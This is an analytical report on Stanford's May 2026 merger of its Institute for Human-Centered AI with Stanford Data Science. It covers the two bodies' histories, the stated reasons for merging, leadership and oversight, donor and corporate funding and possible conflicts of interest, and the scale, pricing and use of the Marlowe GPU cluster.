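# The merger of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and Stanford Data Science

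## What Stanford merged, and the reasons it gave

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) does research, teaching and policy work on artificial intelligence. On 4 May 2026, Stanford University announced that it was merging the institute with Stanford Data Science (SDS), its campus-wide program for research with large datasets. The merged institute keeps the HAI name and has a single director, the computer scientist James Landay. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026), the institute works in three areas: using AI and data science to make discoveries across fields, transforming education from school through adult life, and doing research that examines and shapes AI's effects on society.

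By the university's count, the original HAI brought a network of more than 400 scholars, a corporate affiliates program and $60 million in cumulative grant funding. SDS brought a shared computing cluster called Marlowe and a fellowship program for young researchers. Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, calls the result "the front door for AI at Stanford". Most accounts of the merger come from Stanford, as do most of the older records of the two organizations, but the older records are a useful check because the people who wrote them had no merger to justify.

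### The original HAI

HAI began with a conversation in the summer of 2016 between the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her neighbor John Etchemendy, a philosopher who was then Stanford's provost. Li told him that the people building AI came from too narrow a set of backgrounds, mostly mathematics, computer science and engineering. She wanted the humanities and social sciences to influence the technology. As the two recall in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Li then brought in Landay, who specializes in how people interact with computers, and Chris Manning, who works on machine learning and linguistics. Etchemendy joined as co-director after stepping down as provost in 2017. Stanford presented the project as an initiative in October 2018 and launched it as an institute on 18 March 2019.

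The 2026 announcement credits Li, Etchemendy, Landay and Manning as founders. At the launch, Adams's *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* named Li and Etchemendy as the leaders and listed Landay and Manning among six associate directors. Crediting all four as founders seems fair, since by Li and Etchemendy's own account Landay and Manning were developing the idea from 2017.

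Three principles guided the institute from the start: researchers should study and forecast AI's impact on people and steer its development accordingly; AI applications should augment human abilities, not replace humans; and the field should aim for machine intelligence as subtle as the human kind. The first two describe what "human-centered AI" usually means, with research and design considering effects on users, communities and society from the beginning. The third is a technical research goal, which gave people who build AI systems a place in the institute beside those who study the consequences.

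HAI launched in 2019 with 200 participating faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools and a plan to hire at least 20 more. That number can't be compared directly with the 400 scholars of 2026, because "participating faculty" and a "network" of "scholars" are different groups, and the announcement doesn't break down the larger number. It is safer to read the 400 as a measure of reach than of staff.

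Part of that reach came from HAI's earlier combination with the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL), which the computer scientist John McCarthy founded in 1963. In February 2025, SAIL became a joint laboratory of HAI and the Computer Science Department, according to the university's statement, Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL)* (2025). In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin to Lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025), the new director called this "not a big change", since more than 40 of SAIL's core faculty already had some tie to HAI. SAIL would become a center within HAI and use its communications, events and fundraising staff, but would continue to direct its own research and teaching.

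The term "joined forces" is therefore accurate, unlike "absorbed". Stanford had already used this looser arrangement fifteen months before it chose a full merger with SDS.

### Stanford Data Science

*Academic Data Science Centers in the United States* (Katz, 2018) defines data science as a way of doing research that uses computing, statistics, mathematics and the tools of a particular field to extract knowledge from large volumes of data. Data science overlaps with AI in machine learning, which fits models to data so that a computer can find patterns and make predictions. The two fields differ mainly in purpose. A data scientist typically wants a conclusion about the world, such as whether a drug caused a recovery, while an AI researcher typically wants a system that can do something, such as translate a text or steer a robot.

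SDS was an initiative of the vice provost and dean of research, who is responsible for research across the university, so it belonged to no single school. Emmanuel Candès, a mathematician and statistician, led it from 2018 until the end of March 2025, when the economist Guido Imbens took over. By then, according to Stanford University's *Guido W. Imbens named director of Stanford Data Science*, SDS had five research centers and took in 30 doctoral students a year from all seven schools. It also recruited professors, and its *Annual Update* (2024) reports four early-career appointments in a single year.

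Stanford had an earlier organization with almost the same name as SDS, the Stanford Data Science Initiative. This is why Katz's survey of data science centers at 20 American universities dates the launch of Stanford's to 2014, four years before the university's own date for SDS. The Initiative was running by April 2014, when a seminar program from Stanford University (2014) listed the computer scientist Hector Garcia-Molina as its director. Corporate membership fees funded it. About 20 companies each paid either $100,000 or $500,000 a year, roughly $4 million in total, and most of the money went to research projects. Katz describes it as a "virtual" organization, with no space of its own and no power to create faculty posts. Leskovec (2017), one of its later co-directors, counted 42 faculty members and senior researchers from more than 20 departments.

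As the survey was going to press, Katz added a note that Stanford had just launched an initiative intended to create a major university-wide data science organization. That initiative was SDS, so the body that merged into HAI dates from 2018. An orientation notice from Stanford HAI (2025) still used the old name, inviting people to meet the "Stanford Data Science Initiative" in October 2025.

The earlier initiative's history anticipates the argument of 2026. Katz reports that Stanford set it up after faculty and administrators concluded that harder research problems needed larger interdisciplinary teams and more money. Each company could direct part of its fee to research it liked, and the planners expected this money to go to a few flagship projects. Instead, the companies picked small, unrelated projects, some led by professors outside the initiative, and the research program fragmented.

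### One building, planned for two

HAI and Stanford Data Science both came out of a long-range planning process that Stanford opened to its faculty, students and staff in 2017. When HAI launched in 2019, Adams wrote that it and a new Data Science Institute would together anchor a planned 200,000-square-foot building.

HAI then dropped out of the plan. In December 2020 the university's trustees approved the concept and site of a building for computing and data research. Stanford University's *Stanford trustees express gratitude for campus pandemic response* lists the building's occupants as programs in statistics, computer science, symbolic systems (a major that combines computing with the study of mind and language) and related fields. It mentions HAI only as one of several initiatives that the trustees discussed. Three months later a planning document for the county, Stanford University's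 *Bridge Building ASA submission* (2021), described the project as a hub for data science at 389 Jane Stanford Way.

That is now the address of the Computing and Data Science building, known at Stanford as CoDa. It is probably the building in the 2019 plan, though this is an inference. Architects began work on it in 2019, according to The Stanford Daily's *Computing and Data Science building opens its doors* (2025), and data science remained at the center of the design. Construction ran from 2022 to 2024, and faculty began moving in on 21 January 2025.

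CoDa covers 167,000 square feet, about a sixth less than the building Stanford described in 2019. Stanford University's *CoDa marks new era for computing and data science at Stanford* (2025) lists its occupants as the Departments of Computer Science and Statistics, SDS, a social research program called Stanford Impact Labs, and the data scientists who oversee Marlowe. The building was the first proper home for SDS, which had been borrowing rooms in another hall. The original HAI stayed in the Gates Computer Science Building at 353 Jane Stanford Way, the address on Stanford HAI's *Contact Us* page before the merger. Stanford's accounts of the building don't explain why the plan changed.

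David Studdert, the vice provost and dean of research, was speaking figuratively in May 2026 when he described bringing AI and data science "together under one roof". The two organizations had offices on the same street, and the announcement included no plan to move either.

### Why merge?

Stanford gave three main reasons. None of them strictly requires a merger, although two contain a part that cooperation would handle badly.

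Landay's first reason is speed. In an interview on the day of the announcement, Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), Landay said that the founders had expected AI to be consequential but had not foreseen how fast it would change life. He said that the time left to shape it for the public good had become much shorter, and that adding a few initiatives to existing work would not be enough. This is a good argument for urgency but a weaker one for merging, because faster research needs money, engineers and computing time, which Stanford could also have given to two separate organizations. The reorganization itself also took time, since Landay, Li and Imbens had to lead a transition team before the merged institute could start. A merger can plausibly speed up decisions, because one director can set a priority that two would have to negotiate.

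Studdert's reason was that data science and AI "share the same mathematical foundations and computational infrastructure". Shared mathematics is a weak reason to merge, since statistics and computer science also share a great deal of it and remain separate departments at Stanford, though now in the same building. Shared infrastructure is a better reason. The graphics processing units (GPUs) on which researchers train most AI models are expensive, and so are the people who keep them running, so two organizations with separate clusters would pay for much of the same work twice. But Marlowe already existed, and the original HAI could have obtained time on it by agreement. The case for common management is stronger for the next cluster, for which someone has to raise the money and decide whose work comes first.

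Studdert added that the merger would open up opportunities that neither organization could have reached alone. The announcement gives no example of one.

The third reason comes closest to giving examples. Landay called the unification "essential" and pointed to healthcare delivery, the formation of the cosmos and improving education systems as problems that need both large, often sensitive datasets and the ability to apply AI at scale. By this account, HAI had the human-centered approach, and SDS had the data expertise, the cluster and the research centers.

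That is too strong. Stanford HAI's annual report for 2024–25 (Stanford HAI, 2025) lists RAISE Health, a joint initiative with Stanford's medical school on the responsible use of AI in biomedical research, teaching and patient care, and HAI and the medical school have not merged. It is also unclear whether a merger makes sensitive data easier to obtain. HAI and SDS were both parts of Stanford, so an agreement with a hospital or a school district would presumably have bound the same university either way.

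Cooperation does tend to fail in long, expensive projects. Landay wants teams of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers and program managers who need salaries for years. If two organizations share the cost, either can lose interest. The old Data Science Initiative's flagship projects also suffered once many separate payers began choosing the projects. An institute that controls its own budget, posts and computing time can commit to a large project and stay with it. This seems to be the best argument for the merger, but it depends on how much of the money comes without conditions set by donors and companies.

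The two organizations cooperated before May 2026. SDS took part in HAI's orientation in October 2025, and Stanford's computer science calendar listed joint "HAI & SDS" seminars in the spring of 2026. The annual report for 2024–25 had already announced that the two would become a single institute in the year ahead, so these joint events may have been the first steps of a merger Stanford had decided on, rather than a trial of cooperation.

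The need for a new SDS director may also have contributed to the merger, although Stanford did not give this as a reason. Candès stepped down as SDS director in March 2025 and Imbens returned to teaching and research early in 2026, so SDS would have needed its third director in about a year. The coming merger could equally have freed Imbens to leave.

The merger may have a downside for data science. In December 2020 Candès told the trustees that data science at Stanford needed to be "horizontal", meaning present throughout the university. SDS's centers covered subjects such as sustainability, astrophysics and causal science (the study of how to tell cause from correlation), where much of the work is statistics that few people would call AI. The centers' researchers now belong to an institute with only AI in its name. The mission statement and the first of the three areas of work still include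 data science, and Candès, who founded SDS, has stayed on as an associate director in charge of computing resources, which suggests that he, at least, thinks the two aims are compatible.

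## Who runs the institute and who pays for it

In 2025, Li, Landay and Etchemendy were Denning Co-Directors of the original HAI, and Imbens directed SDS. Landay now runs the merged institute alone, as Denning Director. Li and Etchemendy have become advisors, and Imbens has gone back to teaching and research.

### The director and his colleagues

Landay sets the institute's agenda. He announced that openness would be its defining commitment, and he is working out what "human-centered" should require of a research project in practice. By 2022 he was HAI's vice director and faculty director of research, and he led its grant programs, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023).

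Russell Wald, the executive director, heads the staff. He built HAI's policy program before becoming deputy director in November 2023. Stanford HAI (2023) described that post as covering research, education, policy, corporate programs and administration. His current duties are probably at least as broad, since executive director is a more senior position.

Below Landay are the faculty associate directors, professors who help steer the institute, lead its events and talk to journalists and policymakers. The three who joined in 2023 agreed to serve for three years. The leadership list in Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* has twelve associate directors, twice as many as the annual report for 2024–25. (Individual entries on the same page still give the title to three others, including Manning, one of the founders.)

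Candès has the most clearly defined job of the twelve associate directors. He is responsible for computing resources and, as faculty director of the Marlowe cluster, sets its scientific direction. Ramesh Johari co-directs the Causal Science Center, which began under SDS. Chiara Sabatti is a statistician and Risa Wechsler an astrophysicist, and SDS was active in both fields. So about a third of the associate directors come from SDS or from fields it served, which is some reassurance that data science won't disappear inside an AI institute.

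Etchemendy remains as a senior fellow and advisor, with no stated management duties.

Li has two new posts. She co-chairs the institute's advisory council, and she keeps the titles of founding director and senior fellow. She also advises Levin on AI across all seven schools, covering research, partnerships, education and student careers. Stanford's interview with the new leaders calls her a "senior advisor", but the announcement and Stanford University's *Human-Centered AI at Stanford* both use "special advisor". Li described the work as helping the university act strategically and connecting the AI work of its different parts. The advisory post covers more of the university than her role as co-director did, but it probably gives her less direct power because she has to persuade the president instead of helping to run an institute.

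The other co-chair is John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who is also a special advisor to HAI. Stanford HAI (2021) listed him as a council member five years before the merger.

### Who can overrule the director

HAI sits outside Stanford's seven schools, so no school dean supervises it. The university's *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers* (1982, last revised in 2007) sets the rules for such bodies, which are independent of the schools but not of the university. A formally organized research program with professors from more than one school reports to the vice provost and dean of research, now Studdert.

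Stanford's announcement doesn't specify HAI's reporting line, but the institute fits this description. It has professors from every school, and it appoints senior fellows, which the policy allows only designated policy centers and institutes to do. SDS was already part of Studdert's office. Landay therefore almost certainly reports to Studdert.

That gives Studdert a good deal of power over the institute. The dean of research oversees the scope, direction, administration and resources of independent institutes, according to Stanford University's *Research Offices*. The university must also review each institute periodically, and an institute continues only if the dean affirms it. After a review, the dean can renew the institute, rewrite its charter, turn it into an academic department or close it. Studdert supervises 15 independent units, according to Stanford University's *Office of the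 Vice Provost and Dean of Research*. One of the office's senior associate vice provosts, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz, is also a senior fellow at HAI.

The policy also limits what any director can do, because an independent institute can't admit students or award degrees, and can offer courses for credit only if a department also lists them. It normally has no professorships outside the departments, although the provost can approve exceptions.

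Levin's phrase "the front door for AI at Stanford" describes the access HAI provides better than the control it has. HAI can pay for research, bring people together and direct visitors to the right laboratory, but the departments still admit students, award degrees and make most faculty appointments. Li advises Levin directly on university-wide matters, not through Landay. HAI is also not the only entrance for companies, since the Stanford AI Lab has had its own affiliates program for a small number of large firms.

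Stanford has not described any formal powers for the advisory council. In 2022 HAI presented it as a group of leaders from science, civil society and business who gave expert advice on the institute's mission and programs. In the May 2026 interview with Stanford HAI, Hennessy said it would offer an outside perspective and help "identify and secure the resources" that the institute needs. Neither description includes approving a budget, appointing a director or choosing research projects. Under the university's policy, the dean decides whether to close or reshape an institute.

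Council members can still have influence because some of them give money. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, chaired the council in 2022. In that fiscal year, a gift from Hoffman and Michelle Yee funded more than half of the research grants that HAI issued. A chair can't give Landay orders, but a director would be reluctant to ignore a donor of that size. Stanford HAI's *Reid Hoffman* still lists Hoffman as a council member.

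### The transition

Imbens had led the Causal Science Center for five years when he took over SDS in April 2025. He shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for methods of inferring cause and effect from observational data. Nobody mentioned a merger when Stanford announced the appointment that March. Imbens said in *Guido Imbens named director of Stanford Data Science*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), that he looked forward to growing the SDS research community and extending its work into policy.

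HAI's 2024–25 annual report made the plan public. Levin referred to Stanford's "Institute for Human-Centered AI and Data Science" in *All About AI* (2026), a column in the winter issue of Stanford Magazine. The name Stanford announced in May leaves out data science, so either Stanford was considering a longer name and dropped it, or Levin was describing the institute loosely.

Landay and Li, two of the transition team's three leaders, came from the original HAI. The third, Imbens, was SDS's last director. He left early in 2026, before the public announcement, and isn't listed among the leaders or senior fellows on HAI's people page. The only reason Stanford HAI gave for his departure in its announcement was that he wanted to concentrate on teaching and research. Candès, SDS's first director, is the merged institute's senior link to SDS.

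The staff are the clearest evidence that the two organizations have merged in practice as well as on paper. Stanford HAI's *Marlowe* lists six research data scientists and program staff under HAI, including Craig Kapfer, who directs the Marlowe cluster. They help professors adapt their code to run on many chips at once, but the engineers who operate the cluster belong to the university's IT department.

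Research funding has changed too. HAI invited proposals in "human-centered AI and data science" for its 2026 seed grants, which Stanford Report advertised with a deadline of 18 August. A statistician with no particular interest in AI can apparently now apply to HAI for a first grant, though it isn't clear from the call how HAI will divide the money between the two fields.

Fundraising material has been slower to change. Stanford University's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page for potential donors, reports the merger and names Landay, Li and Hennessy as leaders, but the projects it describes come from the original HAI and its partners, and none from SDS. They include a study of racial bias in tax audits and a system that looks for forced labor in the Amazon.

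Stanford has said little about how the merger affected jobs. Neither the announcement nor Landay's May interview gives staff numbers or lists any program that ended. At least two SDS activities seem to have survived. The announcement refers to the Data Science Scholars program, SDS's fellowship for doctoral students, as ongoing, and Stanford Report covered a 2026 symposium on AI and reproducible science held by CORES, a center for open science that SDS built.

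### Income and spending

Landay's plans depend on how much money the institute has and how freely he can use it. The original HAI's published accounts show how much money it had in the years before the merger and give limited information about how freely it could be used. The table compares fiscal 2022 with fiscal 2025, both of which ended in August.

| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2025 |
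|---|---|---|
| **Income** | **64.9** | **36.2** |
| Gifts and other income | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| Endowment payouts | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Sponsored research | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Cloud computing credits | 3.2 | not listed |
| **Spending** | **29.3** | **34.5** |
| Research | 14.0 | 12.6 |
| Operations | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Community and programs | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Fellows and research scholars | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Facilities | 2.0 | not listed |

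(The 2022 report gives total spending as $27.3 million, but that leaves out the $2 million it lists for facilities.)

Income fell by 44% between the two years while spending rose by 18%. The fall in income is probably less serious than it looks, because gifts arrive irregularly and a large one can pay for several years of work. The $64.9 million HAI took in during 2022 may reflect an unusually good year for fundraising, and it spent less than half of that money that year. In 2025 it took in $1.7 million more than it spent, so nothing in these accounts suggests that the original HAI needed a merger to stay solvent. Stanford's announcement and interview don't mention savings or budget cuts as a motive either.

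HAI depends heavily on donors. Gifts and other income supplied 83.5% of the total in 2025. Endowment payouts, the yearly sums a university draws from invested gifts, supplied about 13%. These payouts are HAI's most dependable income, and they doubled in three years. Sponsored research, in which an outside body pays for a specific project, brought in less than 4%.

The accounts don't separate gifts that Landay can spend as he likes from gifts with conditions attached. They also don't list company membership fees separately, which are presumably included in "gifts and other income". So nobody outside Stanford can tell from the accounts how much money is available for the long projects that are the best argument for the merger.

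They also end eight months before the merger and leave out SDS. The newest report in Stanford HAI's *HAI Annual Reports* is for 2024–25, and neither it nor the announcement gives a budget for the merged institute.

### Grants and gifts

The $60 million in Stanford's announcement is the total that HAI has given out in research grants since 2019, according to the university's page on human-centered AI. That averages about $8.5 million a year over seven years, which is plausible, since HAI issued $11.1 million in grants in fiscal 2022 and $5.7 million in fiscal 2025. The total does not indicate how much the merged institute can spend.

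Grants fell by almost half between those two years. Hoffman-Yee grants, the large awards for interdisciplinary teams, went from $6 million to $3 million. Credits for commercial cloud computing dropped from $3.2 million to less than $400,000. Seed grants rose from just under $2 million to $2.3 million. HAI also reports distributing more than $12.8 million in research funding to faculty in 2024–25, over twice the total for these three kinds of grant, but doesn't break down the larger figure.

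Seed grants fund early results for ideas that aren't yet strong enough to attract outside money. The geologist Jef Caers, for example, used one to build a prototype AI system to help store carbon dioxide in salty water deep underground, and an Austrian company later gave the work significant support. Larger grants are harder to win. Proposals for the 2022 Hoffman-Yee awards went through a faculty review and a separate review of their ethical and social risks.

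HAI also funds research jointly with Stanford organizations outside the merger. In November 2026 it announced another round of projects with the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute on psychiatric disease, brain development and AI models inspired by human experience. In 2021–22 it gave more than $1 million in grants jointly with the university's center for AI in medical imaging.

Donors also pay for people. According to the announcement, they have funded endowed professorships, the Data Science Scholars program, the HAI Graduate Fellowship program and the institute's research grants. Yejin Choi, a language model researcher HAI recruited in 2025, holds a professorship named for the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. The directorship is named Denning, presumably after the family of Steve Denning, a vice chair of the advisory council in 2022. Gifts like these are valuable because they last, but a donor who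 endows a chair or a fellowship has usually decided what the money is for, so Landay can't use a graduate fellowship to pay a software engineer.

### What companies pay for

Companies support HAI mainly through its affiliates program, which has three levels. Strategic members pay $1 million a year, Impact members $350,000 and Ecosystem members $75,000, according to Stanford HAI's *Industry*. All members are invited to conferences, seminars and executive breakfasts, and may nominate speakers for HAI events.

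The two higher levels also come with a "wallet", a part of the fee that goes toward research the member wants to support. An Impact member has $200,000 for broad research themes. A Strategic member has $550,000 and can use it for particular professors' projects that match the company's priorities. HAI tells Strategic members that they are "part of that research, not just an audience for it". The company can pay for a project directly, send one of its researchers to Stanford as a visiting scholar, or have an expert mentor a Stanford professor's doctoral student.

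In 2022, a company that bought a $1 million membership got a wallet of $400,000, or 40% of the fee, according to a brochure from Stanford HAI (2022). The wallet has since risen to 55% of the fee, which leaves HAI with $150,000 less a year from each such member to spend on its own priorities.

Stanford HAI's 2025 brochure, *HAI Founding Members Program*, lists a more expensive level at $5 million a year for three years. The wallet is $1.155 million a year, so HAI keeps more than three-quarters of the fee for other purposes. One founding member's fee would have supplied about 14% of HAI's income in 2025. The brochure quotes executives from Google, IBM and Wells Fargo. HAI's industry page still has a heading for founding members but gives no price.

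HAI's program may be scattering money across small projects, as the old Data Science Initiative did. In 2024–25 HAI funded more than 50 new projects for just over 40 professors, in subjects including marketing, insurance and financial technology. One resulting paper is about statistical arbitrage, a way of trading on small differences in price, and another describes software agents that simulate human behavior. These projects may be good, but they aren't the large-team work that Landay wants. The wallets will probably keep funding small projects unless HAI persuades several companies to combine theirs. The themes that Impact members support may be a step toward this.

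Stanford limits what members can buy. Information, data and results from a visiting researcher's stay must be available to all members and the public, and HAI intends to release the program's software under open-source terms. A company can therefore pay to get attention for a question, but these terms don't let it keep the results private. HAI doesn't list a governing board seat among its benefits, though some other Stanford programs have offered one. The Stanford Daily reported in *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* that companies paying $250,000 a year in the university's Natural Gas Initiative received a permanent seat on a board that helped set research priorities.

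### Industry ties and conflicts of interest

The more serious concern is that the same companies are connected to HAI in several ways at once, Google most clearly. Google employees have participated in the Founding Members Program, according to Jeff Dean, one of the company's senior scientists. In 2021–22 HAI gave 48 professors $2.5 million in credits for Google's cloud computing service. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, sits on HAI's advisory council, according to Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index*. When HAI opened in 2019, Li had recently finished two years as Google's chief AI scientist, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). In the other direction, HAI's deputy director, Michael Sellitto, left in June 2022 to work for the AI company Anthropic.

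None of this is evidence that a company changed a research result. HAI has done work that AI companies may not welcome. It scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models, and its researchers contributed to a report that California legislators used when they debated a law on the most advanced AI systems. Company money is more likely to influence which questions researchers choose than to change their results. That influence is hard to detect because there is no record of the studies that nobody proposed.

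HAI's annual report for 2024–25 lists a June 2025 podcast that introduced Li as the founder of World Labs, an AI company. If she still has a role or financial stake there, it could conflict with her new position at Stanford, because she advises Levin on partnerships as well as research. World Labs could compete with a company that wants to work with Stanford, or seek a partnership itself. The advisory council is less of a concern because it doesn't choose projects.

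Stanford has a single policy for conflicts of interest, where a private stake could affect someone's judgment, and conflicts of commitment, where outside work takes time owed to the university. The university tightened this policy in March 2023. According to Stanford's *Recent Policy Updates*, the new version defined which activities need advance approval, required more people to disclose outside interests and allowed for a central committee on conflicts. Individual schools can have their own procedures.

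These rules would almost certainly require a professor who founds a company to disclose it to the university. But Stanford's public announcement of Li's two new posts doesn't mention World Labs or explain how Levin would handle advice that touched on the company's business.

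## The Marlowe computing cluster

Outsiders can check Marlowe more easily than any other part of the merger because Stanford publishes the cluster's size, prices and rules. SDS managed it from October 2024, and HAI now manages it with the dean of research's office and University IT. Studdert argued that AI and data science use the same infrastructure. If he is right, the use of Marlowe should show it.

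### The machine

Marlowe consists of 31 computers, or nodes, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, for a total of 248. Stanford HAI's *About Marlowe* also lists 5.5 petabytes of storage (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), with 2.5 petabytes of fast working space for running jobs and 3 for project files and home directories. The racks are at SLAC, the national accelerator laboratory that Stanford operates.

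For training AI, the connections between chips matter as much as the number of chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model), because the computer has to store the parameter, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. The largest model that Stanford has reported training on Marlowe has 80 billion parameters, so training it takes about 1,280 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 16 H100s and leave no room for the data.

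Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describes several ways to divide the work among GPUs, in order of difficulty. With data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. With tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the calculations inside each layer of the model, so they must exchange results at every layer. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds different layers and passes its results to the next GPU. Argonne advises keeping tensor parallelism within a single node because it requires constant communication.

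According to Stanford HAI, each GPU in Marlowe can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with the others in its node. That figure counts traffic in both directions. Each node also has eight outside links of 400 gigabits a second, which works out at 50 gigabytes a second per GPU in each direction, so the links inside a node are about nine times as fast. Even the outside links are very fast compared with an ordinary office network. Without such fast links, the GPUs in a large run would spend much of their time waiting for each other.

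In December 2024 Stanford said it would invest $30 million in Marlowe. The money pays for a team of research data scientists, operating costs and help with collaboration as well as hardware, according to Stanford Report's *Stanford welcomes first GPU-based supercomputer*. Stanford didn't break down the total or say how many years it has to last.

### From application to a large run

Any Stanford professor can apply to use Marlowe, and doctoral students and postdocs work under a professor's account. The professor who leads the group (the principal investigator) briefly describes the research and estimates how many GPU-hours it will take, where a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Most new groups are running jobs within a week, according to Stanford HAI's *Apply for access to Marlowe*.

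A group new to Marlowe gets 5,000 free GPU-hours, enough to run one eight-GPU node for 26 days. According to Stanford Data Science's *Free Introductory GPU Hours to Unlock Marlowe’s Potential for Breakthrough Research*, the group must use them in the next operating cycle after it joins. A cycle lasts about 12 weeks.

Scheduling software then puts each job into one of three queues. The table combines HAI's price list with the limits in its *SLURM on Marlowe*.

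| | Preempt | Batch | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Groups with basic access | New groups' free hours, medium projects | Large projects |
| Largest job | Varies with demand | 16 nodes for 2 days | 31 nodes for 30 days |
| Price per GPU-hour, January to August 2026 | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Price per GPU-hour from 1 September 2026 | $0.25 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

Jobs in the preempt queue are cheaper because the scheduler can interrupt them. When a batch or hero job needs a node, the scheduler stops any preempt job running there, puts it back in the queue and restarts it from the beginning. Users can reduce the amount of lost work by saving their progress regularly. The queue suits short experiments and work that divides into many independent pieces, and it uses GPUs that would otherwise sit idle.

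The free hours, oddly, run in the better batch queue. A new group therefore starts with jobs that the scheduler won't normally interrupt, and when the free hours run out it has to move to the preempt queue or apply for a project. (HAI describes basic access as free but also lists a price for it. The likeliest reading is that joining costs nothing and the computing does.)

A medium project can use up to 10,000 GPU-hours in a cycle, enough to run five GPUs continuously for about 12 weeks. At the current price, this costs at most $3,000. The largest permitted batch job would use 6,144 GPU-hours, more than half of the allowance, in two days. Applicants must write two to four pages on what computing they need, how ready their code is and how well it runs on more chips, according to Stanford HAI's *Project application guide*.

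Large projects start at 10,000 GPU-hours and have no stated upper limit. Marlowe's staff use "hero run" for a long job that reserves most of the cluster for one team. HAI's staff coordinate the schedule for large projects because one job in the hero queue can occupy the whole machine for a month.

The merger may have changed who approves these projects. When SDS managed Marlowe, its staff reviewed applications and a faculty committee also reviewed the large ones, according to Stanford Data Science's *Getting Access*. The newer version, Stanford HAI's *Getting Started*, assigns reviews to "the HAI team" and doesn't mention a committee, though HAI may still have one. Losing the committee would be a pity, because every large project takes computing time from other professors, who are more likely to accept a decision made by their colleagues.

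Stanford didn't charge for Marlowe until 9 July 2025. In September 2026 it raised the rates by 5 cents per GPU-hour, which is 20% for projects and 25% for interruptible jobs. Storage for project files costs another $20 per terabyte a month. Studdert's office sets the rates and promises at least a month's notice of an increase.

### The people who help

HAI pairs every principal investigator with one of Marlowe's research data scientists, who adapt code to run on many GPUs and advise on whether a job belongs on Marlowe. Some jobs need ordinary processors more than GPUs, and a few are so big that they should run at a national computing center.

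Marlowe's technical staff are also researchers. One has modeled blood flow, another works on the early universe, and a third built tools for immunology on Marlowe before joining the staff. When SDS set up the team, it said their contributions should be worthy of authorship on scientific papers, which is more credit than universities usually give technical staff.

The team is small for this job. Below Kapfer, HAI lists a program manager and four research scientists, two of whom have joint appointments elsewhere at Stanford. Marlowe had supported 200 research groups by November 2026, or 50 for each scientist. Not all of those groups are active at once, but a professor who expects a close partner will probably get something more like a consultant. HAI also holds office hours twice a month, and SDS started a one-unit course on GPU computing in autumn 2025, so groups can learn some of what they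 need without individual help.

### How much researchers use it

Marlowe passed 3 million GPU-hours on 31 August 2026 and 200 research groups on 24 November, according to Stanford HAI's *Events & Updates*. Users could first run work on 18 October 2024, 682 days before the GPU-hour milestone. Running all 248 GPUs continuously over that period would have provided about 4.06 million GPU-hours, so researchers used about 74% of Marlowe's capacity.

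That average includes a trial period when only selected groups had access, before Marlowe opened to the rest of Stanford on 24 January 2025. If the trial users had done nothing, average use since the opening would be 86%, so the true figure is probably between the overall average and 86%. Either would be good for a shared cluster, which can't run at 100% because the scheduler has to leave some GPUs idle until enough are free for a big job, and staff have to shut the machine down for maintenance.

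Candès predicted in 2024 that Marlowe would be "oversubscribed on day one". The 74% average neither confirms nor refutes this, since researchers could be waiting in line at busy times while GPUs sit idle at others. Stanford had 331 applications on file from a form that closed in July 2025, though some groups may have applied more than once. Wait times for batch jobs would be a better measure of shortage than any of these numbers.

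Stanford describes Marlowe as serving all seven schools, but the 15 professors who use it in Stanford HAI's *Researcher profiles* come from only three. Eight are in engineering, five in medicine and two in humanities and sciences. These are showcase projects, not a sample, but a university that wanted to advertise breadth would probably have chosen projects from more schools.

The research subjects vary more than the schools do. Andreas Tolias, who studies vision, trained a model on recordings from 3 million neurons in 330 mice. The microbiologist Jeffrey Glenn is adapting AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of molecules, for drug discovery. His group trained the model further, which raised its share of high-quality structures on a standard test from 13% to 62%.

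All 15 of these groups build, train or adapt AI models. Even Candès, a statistician, uses Marlowe to study synthetic training data and AI reasoning. This is good evidence for Studdert's point about infrastructure, because a data science program built the cluster and its best-known users work on AI. It also supports the worry that traditional statistics, most of which doesn't need a hundred GPUs, will matter less in an institute organized around a cluster like this.

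### Three teams with most of the machine

Dan Yamins, who works in both psychology and computer science, led the first hero run. His group studies how brains predict the physical world and builds what it calls counterfactual world models, which learn to predict how an action would change a scene. In February 2026, as a test of Marlowe, the group trained an 80-billion-parameter model on internet video for 24 hours, using 24 nodes (192 GPUs).

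Stanford HAI's *Milestone* reports that the test reached 45% "model FLOPS utilization", the share of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that goes into the model's own calculations. The rest goes to communication, waiting and overhead. For a university team on a new machine, 45% is a good result, although a 24-hour test can't show how often hardware would fail in a month.

The real run began on 27 May 2026. Stanford HAI's *First Hero Run Scheduled* (2026) describes a 30-day reservation of the same 192 GPUs to train PSI-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that was called PSI2-30B in Stanford's earlier plans. The group chose a model less than half the size of the one it had tested, probably because a larger model needs more computing for every example and Marlowe's rules limit jobs to 30 days.

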